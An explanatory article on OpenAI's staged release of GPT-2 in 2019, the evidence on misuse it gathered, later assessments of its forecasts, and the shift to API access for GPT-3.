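# Later judgments of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

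## What OpenAI withheld in 2019 and what it reported afterwards

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Over the following nine months, OpenAI published four versions of increasing size, ending with the full model in November. AI researchers at the time usually shared their trained models freely, so the decision attracted wide press coverage and a good deal of anger. People still disagree about whether the caution was warranted.

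Parameters are the numbers in a language model that training adjusts to improve its predictions, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The values of the parameters after training are the model's weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone who has them can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts.

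OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had recommended. Given an opening, the model continued it in the same style, often coherently for a page or more. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical ones. It repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. A journalist who tried it for MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* found its output often remarkably realistic, but much of it "superficially coherent gibberish". GPT-2 could also translate, summarise and answer questions without training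 for those tasks, though less well than specialised systems. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, it scored 63%, against a previous record of 59% and a human score above 95%.

### The February decision

In February OpenAI published the smallest version of the model, the code for generating text from it and a technical paper. It kept back the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. The reason it gave was concern about "large language models being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It named four kinds of misuse that it could imagine:

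- writing misleading news articles;
- impersonating other people online;
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media;
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result, but believed its decision would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It also cited its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

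The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from the press, not from OpenAI's announcement. The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgment to OpenAI. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* traces the coverage to an email that OpenAI sent to selected journalists under embargo. Half of the email concerned GPT-2 and half concerned the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so readers could easily confuse the two. OpenAI's representatives said afterwards that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not rule it out, and that they were worried about text generators as a class. The coverage still had some basis, since OpenAI had withheld the model and given fear of misuse as its reason.

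### From one small model to a staged release

OpenAI's plans in February are less clear than its later accounts suggest. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy publicly in six months, but it gave no schedule for larger versions and no date or condition for publishing the full model. The term "staged release" appears only in an update that OpenAI added in May, where it means publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the May update as a revision of OpenAI's stance. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan" and counting the February model as the first stage. OpenAI may already have had such a plan in February, but it did not publish one then.

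| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Count as first stated | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | samples from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | first version of a report on social impacts, template contract for sharing models |
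| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | updated report, a stronger detector |

The model OpenAI released in February 2019 was about 8% of the size of the full model. The May release was a little under a quarter of the full size, and the August release was half. In May OpenAI judged that the new version carried more risk of misuse than the February model but substantially less than the full one, and that many others could already train a similar model.

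In the May update, OpenAI also said it would share the two largest versions privately with outside researchers. It eventually partnered with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. The template contract required partners to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds. The partners' evidence, which informed OpenAI's decision, is therefore not wholly independent of the company.

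When OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version in August, it reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI said that early results like these made it generally more careful about releasing language models. It still expected to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version changed its mind.

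### The findings of November

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the evidence behind the final release. OpenAI first issued the report in August and then expanded it.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch ran a new survey for it, this time without hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray advertisements and the like. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10:

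| Model | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The difference in ratings between the smallest and middle of these models was statistically significant, but the difference between the middle and largest was not. The largest still produced more stories with perfect ratings than the middle one (19 against 14). Many respondents said they could not follow a logical thread. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. Respondents also tended to explain away inaccuracies if the story seemed plausible.

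OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. This argument concerns only the added risk of releasing the full model, and it works only because the 774-million-parameter version was already public. The survey did not compare the models' output with journalism, since all participants read machine-written text. The stories were also all based on a single news item.

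The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected texts from four ideologies (white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism) and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. They then prompted every copy with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and compared the vocabulary and topics of about 50 outputs from each with the source texts. The outputs grouped fairly cleanly by ideology, with some lapses. The white supremacist model, for example, at one point produced arguments against Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training data had quoted such arguments to rebut them. The experiment showed that a group with the weights and a modest collection of texts could produce propaganda in its own style, but it did not test whether any group was doing so.

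Detection turned out to be difficult. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy in tests where half the samples came from GPT-2 and half from real web pages. People write most of the text on a real website, so even a 5% error rate would produce many false alarms. If one post in a hundred were synthetic and the detector erred equally often on both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and in November it judged 95% too low for a detector to be used alone.

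Detection was harder still when the text came from a larger model or was short; accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words. A detector could also fail badly on text generated with different settings from those used for its training data. The accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which is roughly what an adversary would do. The Middlebury group found that a weak detector could still be useful. The one they tested missed most of the fine-tuned extremist text but almost never flagged human writing, so even a few positive results from one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion.

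OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and had consulted security experts and officials. They found talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few explicit public plans, but no code or documentation for carrying them out. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the launch, and noted that the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning.

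OpenAI added that it could not be aware of all threats. In its report, Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers: amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. The well-resourced groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They were also the hardest to observe, and OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Nine months of monitoring could also reveal little about what people would do with the full model, because until November OpenAI had released only the smaller versions to the public.

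OpenAI had other reasons for release besides the absence of visible misuse. Programmers were using the smaller models to complete code, and others had built tools for grammar correction and creative writing, so OpenAI expected similar benefits from the full version. Outsiders had also replicated the model or published larger ones. By November, OpenAI was saying that it had kept to its stages partly to give the field a complete test case.

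### Reactions in 2019

The response among academic language researchers was largely negative. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarized their complaint that the model was nothing special and the secrecy served to generate publicity. Hugh Zhang of Stanford objected in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that OpenAI was abandoning the openness behind the field's rapid progress. He also argued that people resist a deceptive technology better once they know it well, as they had learned to do with Photoshop. Others thought withholding the model was futile. Howard estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000, and in August a team at Brown University published one, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues presented in *OpenGPT-2* as proof that others could do the same. The main defence was based more on what might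 follow GPT-2 than on GPT-2 itself. Eric Zelikman, also at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that researchers should work out their rules on a case with modest stakes before a more serious one arrived. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and had none, so OpenAI was making one.

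## How the feared misuse compared with what happened

In June 2024 Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, reviewed OpenAI's predictions about GPT-2 in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter. He concluded that all four misuses on OpenAI's list, from misleading news to phishing, had happened, but mostly with much better models that appeared years later. He wrote that the damage so far was smaller than he had expected and that the internet "still has integrity".

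Clark gave this verdict on the list as a whole, without cases or figures for any one item. He had some recent evidence, because OpenAI had announced days earlier that it had shut down covert campaigns to sway public opinion, including some tied to Russia, China and Israel (Michigan Public, *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, 2024). Clark also recalled that he and his colleagues had thought the harms were imminent. OpenAI's 2019 announcement described uses the company could imagine but gave no dates, so the mistake about timing was more in what the staff believed than in what they published.

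### Easy interfaces and cheap content

Clark thought the delay was partly because GPT-2 was inconvenient to use. In 2019 he and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but he later thought that few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, had comparable skill and resources. Anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 had to download the weights, get the software running on suitable hardware, and then fine-tune the model or sift through its output. In Clark's account, misuse spread widely once websites such as ChatGPT let people type a request. He saw the same pattern in images, where abuse rose after thispersondoesnotexist.com began showing visitors computer-generated faces, and again when the image generator Stable Diffusion acquired simple interfaces. He warned that people who build AI are badly placed to guess what others will do with it, because they reason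 from their own abilities.

But ChatGPT also wrote far better than GPT-2, so its popularity with abusers cannot show how much the interface alone mattered. The improvements that make a model better often make it easier to use as well. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) gives an example from extremist propaganda. A user could show GPT-3, the next model in the series, a few tweets or forum posts and get more like them, without the fine-tuning that the Middlebury group had needed for GPT-2.

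Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024 was mass-producing low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI had not included in its list. This resembles the spam that OpenAI did predict, but the people behind it mostly want advertising revenue or sales and need not deceive or attack anyone. By 2022, OpenAI had been similarly surprised to find GPT-3 users promoting dubious medical products. Keeping models away from malicious groups would do little to stop ordinary businesses from filling the web with low-grade content.

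### Clark's lessons about forecasting

Clark thought timing was the hardest thing to forecast. He argued that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee what others will do with it but still have a poor idea of when, on what scale and with how much harm. He compared them to investors who are right about a price but go bankrupt before the market reaches it. He therefore distrusted policies that impose burdens now because someone has imagined a later harm. The history of GPT-2 supports his view, although it is a single case. But a forecaster who cannot say when a harm will arrive also cannot be sure that it is far off.

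Clark also faulted OpenAI for making strong claims with too few experiments. For instance, it had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others, but had not tested whether the model could do this well. He made an exception for the study that compared synthetic news stories with real ones, which he thought had given the debate some factual basis. But OpenAI reported that study only in August 2019, six months after it had decided to withhold the model. The staged release helped to fill the gap, as MIT Technology Review observed that month that OpenAI's partners had begun to measure threats that had previously been speculative. Their work on news and extremist propaganda still left impersonation and phishing untested.

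By 2024 these lessons had made Clark wary of much AI regulation. He had come to disagree with proposals to license AI developers, to make large open-source models harder to deploy or to pause development worldwide, partly because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. He preferred a few measures that would make sense however the technology developed. One came from the GPT-2 announcement, in which OpenAI had urged governments to monitor AI's effects and measure its progress. Yet he conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if models kept improving as he expected.

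### Whether withholding the model produced more copies

Clark suspected that the slow release had backfired because OpenAI's break with usual practice had spurred others to build and publish comparable models. He named Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL as examples. He thought fewer people would have felt a need to "prove us wrong" if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2.

Grover came first, in May 2019. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers and colleagues (2019) presented it as a defence, because a model that could write fake news could also help to recognise it. They argued that developers should release such generators because Grover detected machine-written news well, even when a larger model had produced it. They warned that keeping generators private would leave the public with little protection, while determined adversaries could already train their own. This directly challenged OpenAI's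 reasoning, but Grover had its own purpose and does not seem to have been a protest against staged release, since the Allen Institute for AI, one of the organisations behind it, also released it in stages. Oren Etzioni, the institute's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intention and questioned only the fanfare.

OpenGPT-2 fits Clark's suspicion much better, since the Brown University team built it to prove a point about GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a team member, also gave MIT Technology Review a practical reason. He argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models of this kind were the best tools available for detecting their own output.

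Salesforce released CTRL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, in September. Its researchers had designed it so that users could control the style or subject of the text by placing a short code before the prompt. They cited openness and reproducibility as reasons for publishing the weights, and they may have had OpenAI in mind, but they were mainly interested in this control technique, which GPT-2 lacked.

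Of the three cases, only OpenGPT-2 shows the motive that Clark described, and three are too few to establish how the field would have behaved otherwise. He is probably right that an immediate release would have led to fewer copies, for the simpler reason that nobody needs to rebuild a model they can download. But an immediate release would also have given everyone access to the full model in February. The Brown team shortened the delay by releasing a model of GPT-2's full size after about six months, whereas OpenAI took almost nine.

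### The falling cost of a GPT-2

Even a delay that nobody resented would eventually have failed, Clark argued, because training became so much cheaper. He started from a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubled it to be cautious. For 2024 he calculated a cost of $250 and doubled that as well. The comparison is then between $100,000 and $500:

100,000 ÷ 500 = 200

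The cost fell 200-fold over five years, or by a factor of about 2.9 each year. Clark attributed the fall to better hardware and algorithms.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, has since made a more careful estimate that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a model of the same grade in about three hours for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction over seven years. By March the instructions for *nanochat*, his free software for training small language models, listed a time of two hours and a cost of $48, about 900 times less than in 2019. On spare cloud capacity, which providers sell at a discount, the cost could be closer to $15.

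"The same grade" means an equal or higher score on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests of language and reasoning. Two models with equal scores may still write differently, so the figures do not give the exact price of an identical model, but they leave little doubt about which way the price has moved.

Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls this fast. His argument is strong against withholding GPT-2 permanently, which OpenAI never proposed, but weaker against a nine-month delay. At the rate Clark gave, the cost of training would have roughly halved in that time, and OpenAI had said from the start that some groups could already afford to train a copy. The argument also applies only to a fixed level of ability, since the cost of matching a 2019 model fell even as developers spent far more on training their newest ones.

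### What the absence of misuse can show

By November 2019, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. The model may have been too weak to be useful, the delay may have prevented misuse, likely attackers may not have been interested, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. Choosing between these explanations requires other evidence.

Six months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported on OpenAI's continued monitoring of forums on disinformation, malware and fraud. After a burst of discussion in spring 2019, which the researchers again linked to media coverage, they found fewer instances of experimentation and no successful deployments. They also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups, and learned of no discernible change in operations that might have benefited from language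 models.

Brown and colleagues attributed this mainly to the weakness of the technology. Nobody had convincingly shown that language models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling what they wrote were at an early stage. Unreliable output also had to be checked by people. If a bot writes nonsense 1% of the time, only about ten of every 1,000 messages will be bad, but a person has to read all 1,000 to find them. The researchers expected malicious groups to take more interest once models became consistent and easier to steer.

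The Middlebury researchers concluded from their experiments that GPT-2 could outdo human troll farms in speed and scale, although they acknowledged major limitations. Later evidence favours a lower estimate of its abilities. Karpathy, who has trained many models of this grade, says that talking to one is a bit like talking to a kindergartener.

The same review counts against the idea that the delay alone prevented misuse. By May 2020 the full GPT-2 had been publicly available for half a year, so if attackers had been waiting for it, some sign of them should have appeared. The delay might still have helped by letting the excitement fade before the full release, since interest in misuse followed the headlines. The best test would be a model of similar strength released all at once amid heavy publicity. OpenGPT-2 is only a partial test because it attracted much less attention than GPT-2, but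 its makers published it whole in August 2019, and Brown and colleagues reported no successful deployments for misuse after that either.

Attackers' lack of interest in GPT-2 is hard to separate from the model's lack of quality, because their interest depends on whether a tool beats alternatives such as paying people to write. Internal records showing that a group had tried GPT-2 and dropped it as unreliable would point to poor quality, while records showing that a group had never considered it would point to lack of interest. Influence campaigns did adopt language models once better ones were available, which suggests that quality was a large part of the obstacle.

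Unseen misuse is the hardest possibility to exclude, and the difficulty depends on who the suspected user is. In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that amateurs are misusing the model, and that monitoring would detect this 80% of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the observer should lower the 30% to about 8%. For a state-backed group that monitoring would detect only 20% of the time, the same 30% should fall only to about 26%. OpenAI's forum searches were therefore much better evidence about hobbyists than about intelligence services.

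Researchers could still look for hidden use in social media companies' archives of posts from accounts that the companies later linked to influence campaigns. If GPT-2 detectors flagged a much larger share of posts written after February 2019 than of earlier posts, that would be reason to suspect some campaigns had used the model. Files leaked or seized from the campaigns would be stronger evidence.

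### Disinformation with later models

In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of disinformation, but by 2025 it had stopped testing models for that risk before release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it checks new models for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI would no longer assess before release whether a model could help to swing elections or produce highly effective propaganda. Instead it would rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning, and watch for violations after release.

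Etzioni, who had questioned the fanfare over GPT-2, called this change a mistake because language models had become so persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their rules just as their models were getting closer to posing them. A safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously found the decision reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The decision moved the safeguard from before release to afterwards, which does not show that OpenAI had come to regard disinformation as harmless.

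OpenAI has since reported examples of every misuse on the 2019 list. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers the phishing and scam cases, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) covers the rest.

| Misuse predicted in 2019 | Later example |
|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists |
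| Impersonation | Russian operators circulated fake recordings, including one of a Ukrainian consul in Ecuador |
| Faked social media posts | The Iranian operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian |
| Spam and phishing | OpenAI reported a phishing operation and several scams |

The October 2026 campaigns had more effect than most. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had previously risen above 2. OpenAI gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5. The Russians tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and meddle in local politics. During protests in Bolivia, they spread a fake recording in which a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.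 The ratings are OpenAI's own, but the denials and the articles are public.

The results qualify Clark's judgment that misuse has mattered less than expected, though AI contributed less to them than the ratings might suggest. The Russians worked through a supposed research centre staffed by people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seem to have written much of the centre's published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for recordings, but they appeared to use it mostly for reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

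The Iranians likewise succeeded by persuading editors to print their articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their mass-produced comments, the part of the campaign closest to what OpenAI had feared in 2019, drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, but that AI had made some of the work easier.

OpenAI could describe these campaigns in such detail because the operators used its own service, where it could read their prompts and the reports they drafted. It has no similar access to what people do with downloaded models on their own computers, so its count of campaigns is a minimum.

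## From published weights to API access

OpenAI has been able to watch its users in this way since June 2020, when it began to offer GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. OpenAI had published the weights of the full GPT-2 only seven months earlier, but it did not publish those of GPT-3.

### What an API lets a developer control

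To use GPT-3 in 2020, people first had to apply to OpenAI for access. Those it accepted could send text to its servers, which ran the model and sent back a continuation. The weights stayed on the servers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared such arrangements to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Users get the benefit of the model but never hold the weights, which would let them copy it or remove its safeguards.

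Every request to GPT-3's API went to OpenAI's own machines, so the company could inspect how people used the model. By March 2021 GPT-3 was generating about 4.5 billion words a day, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. Staff could not read that much, so OpenAI built programs to flag suspect text, including one that detected political writing. It also set quotas and reviewed each product built on GPT-3 before it launched. Reviewers asked who would use the product and how open-ended it was, because a tool that lets anyone generate any amount of text on any subject is especially easy to abuse. OpenAI could cut off customers who broke the rules.

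In April 2021, OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Some players then complained that the filter also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". If the makers had been running a downloaded model, OpenAI might never have known about the stories, and it could not have withdrawn access if the makers refused to add a filter.

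With GPT-2, OpenAI could choose only which size to publish and when. Monitoring the smaller versions was an imperfect guide to the larger ones because, as Shevlane pointed out, there is no reason to delay a larger model unless people could misuse it in ways they couldn't misuse a smaller one. OpenAI also couldn't recall a version after publishing it. If OpenAI had discovered serious misuse in September 2019, it could have held back the full model, but the half-size version it published in August would have remained in circulation. Size was also an imprecise control, since a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. With an API, OpenAI could offer its largest model immediately, allow some uses, forbid others and change the rules later.

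OpenAI's control over API access has gaps. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate without access to GPT-3, persuaded a doctoral student to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted the resulting self-help articles online without saying that a machine had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped by choice, not because OpenAI noticed. OpenAI could not tell from the text of a self-help article that someone would pass it off as human writing.

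An API also protects against misuse only while nobody publishes the weights of a comparable model. Outsiders had copied GPT-2 within months, but GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was much harder to copy. Connor Leahy, who had reproduced GPT-2 as a student and decided not to share the result, told Shevlane that one person could not reproduce GPT-3. By February 2022 EleutherAI, the research collective he helped lead, had published a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

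### The three reasons OpenAI gave

When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. The first was revenue, which would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that few organisations besides big companies could run such large models, so an API would make them available to smaller organisations. The third was misuse. OpenAI found it hard to predict what people would do with the models, and thought it "inherently safer" to widen access gradually than to publish something it could not take back.

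The second reason was a real obstacle at the time. If each parameter takes up two bytes, a common format, the weights of GPT-3 alone need

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 gigabytes

of memory, which agrees with the estimate that VentureBeat reported at the launch. The full GPT-2 needs about 3 gigabytes on the same reckoning, and could run on a single graphics processor. But the size of GPT-3 explains only why an API was useful. OpenAI could have sold access to small businesses and also published the weights for anyone able to run them.

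OpenAI's reasons for not publishing GPT-3's weights, earning revenue and preventing misuse, are difficult to separate. A company has to control who uses a model both to charge for it and to stop abuse. Shevlane observed that the misuse controls might have been intentional or a bonus of a business strategy.

### Whether GPT-2 led to the API

OpenAI and its staff have stopped short of saying that the company kept its next model on its own servers because it had learned from GPT-2 that it could not police published weights, though the order of events suggests this.

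In the 2020 announcement, OpenAI answered a question about how it would handle misuse, given its earlier statements about GPT-2. It said that malicious use is difficult to prevent once a model is open source, and that it could do better with the API by approving customers and uses. OpenAI compared the two releases but did not say that one led to the other. That December, co-founder Greg Brockman attached more importance to GPT-2. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), he called the decision not to open-source it the "canonical moment" for the idea that making all of OpenAI's work public was not necessarily good. His comment was about openness in general, not the choice of an API.

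An employee whom Shevlane interviewed under the pseudonym Robin made the most direct connection to GPT-2, describing the move to put models behind an API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". But another employee, under the pseudonym Cameron, recalled that the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool. Researchers wanted more of their colleagues to try the larger models, because they discovered more about a model when more people used it. Staff realised only later that they might have a product. Cameron thought that showing OpenAI could make money would help its relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

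OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a review of the API's first two years, supports Cameron's account. OpenAI's staff at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project, so they filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than they might have.

OpenAI described this history again in March 2024, in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that was gathering views on open-weight models. OpenAI (2024) wrote that with GPT-3 it "again faced the question of how to release it". It quoted two of its motives from 2020, revenue and concern about misuse, but left out another, the size of the models. It did not say that GPT-2 had led it to offer GPT-3 through an API. It said that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish GPT-2 in full, which by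 itself would have been a reason to publish GPT-3 as well.

GPT-2 probably influenced the decision, since at least one employee saw the connection and OpenAI expected the public to ask about it. But nobody has shown that it was decisive. OpenAI needed money, had a model that few customers could run themselves, and had predicted in its 2018 charter that it would publish less. It might well have chosen an API even without the controversy over GPT-2.

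### What OpenAI saw through the API

The 2022 review, by Miles Brundage and seven colleagues, gave the first account of what OpenAI had learned from this closer view. OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. As with GPT-2, it had prepared mainly for disinformation, but it encountered a much wider range of abuse, some of it unanticipated and some more common than expected. The review's two examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

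OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. When it relaxed the limit for a small number of customers, it found that length had little effect on how often people broke its rules. Brundage and his colleagues came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because people could use them to draw attention to existing misleading material.

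The review is good evidence that OpenAI's early picture of misuse was incomplete, but weaker evidence of how common each kind of misuse was, because OpenAI published no counts. People planning a serious disinformation campaign also had reason to avoid a service that vetted its customers and read their output. OpenAI believed it had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off approach, but gave no figures to support this.

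By 2024 OpenAI had a stronger example of the advantage of API access. It told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible with published weights, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. This is true of cutting off their access, but the example does not show how much losing access hindered them.

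### Solaiman's gradient

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. There she argued that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided it into six levels:

| Level | What outsiders can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | nothing, though the developer may announce the system | DeepMind's Gopher |
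| Gradual or staged | successive releases over a period of time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | the model, through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | the model, through requests from users' own programs | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | the weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | all components, including the training data | BLOOM |

Releasing a system more openly makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for anyone to control the risks. More closed releases concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to build such systems. GPT-3's position on the gradient is a compromise because outsiders could test its behaviour but not examine its weights, and OpenAI decided who got access.

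Solaiman classified each system by how it was first released, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it. The "staged" label is slightly awkward because it describes timing, while the other levels describe the kind of access. Each version of GPT-2 was downloadable from the day OpenAI published it.

Shevlane was less troubled by the concentration of power. He accepted that an API gives a company more power, but argued that governments can regulate a service with enforceable rules more easily than software that anyone can copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that both their schemes leave the decision with the developer, and proposes that regulators administer the levels of access instead.

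Solaiman also plotted prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers limited access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. The timeline cannot prove that GPT-2 set the pattern, because models were also growing larger and more valuable over those years, and more big companies were building them. Solaiman suggested that powerful models might need more safeguards, and noted how many large companies had become able to develop models and keep them closed. Either factor could have produced the trend without GPT-2's influence.

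Solaiman also gave no verdict on whether OpenAI had been right. She noted only that the staged release of GPT-2 caused debate and that some people still recommended the method. Her warning about staged release came from the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 Stability AI let people use it on a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later. Solaiman concluded that developers have to guard against leaks during a staged release. She thought that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

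### Available but hard to use

Two years later Solaiman argued that her gradient covered what a developer makes available but left out the means people need to use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) sorted these means into resourcing (chiefly hardware and money), technical usability (such as a simple interface) and utility (such as whether the model works in the user's language).

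Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, is an open-weight model, but running even a compressed version takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. GPT-4's weights are closed, but far more people could use it because sending it a million tokens of text, roughly 750,000 English words, cost $10.

API access also makes models easier to use for people who mean harm. In a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) mentioned the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT. She blamed the model less than how easily someone without technical skill could use it. Her argument fits Clark's view that GPT-2 was too inconvenient to attract much misuse, and it complicates the case for APIs. OpenAI can monitor and exclude people who use its service, but the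 service also opens its models to many who could never have run them themselves. Monitoring also becomes harder as use grows to millions of requests a day, particularly in languages with few safety tools.

### How "staged release" changed its meaning

As developers moved to APIs, they and their critics kept the term "staged release" but used it more loosely. The forum post *Staged release* traces the change. With GPT-2, the term referred to published weights. For a model behind an API, it can mean starting with a weaker version, limiting access to a few users, or disabling some functions, such as fine-tuning, until the developer has found and fixed any problems.

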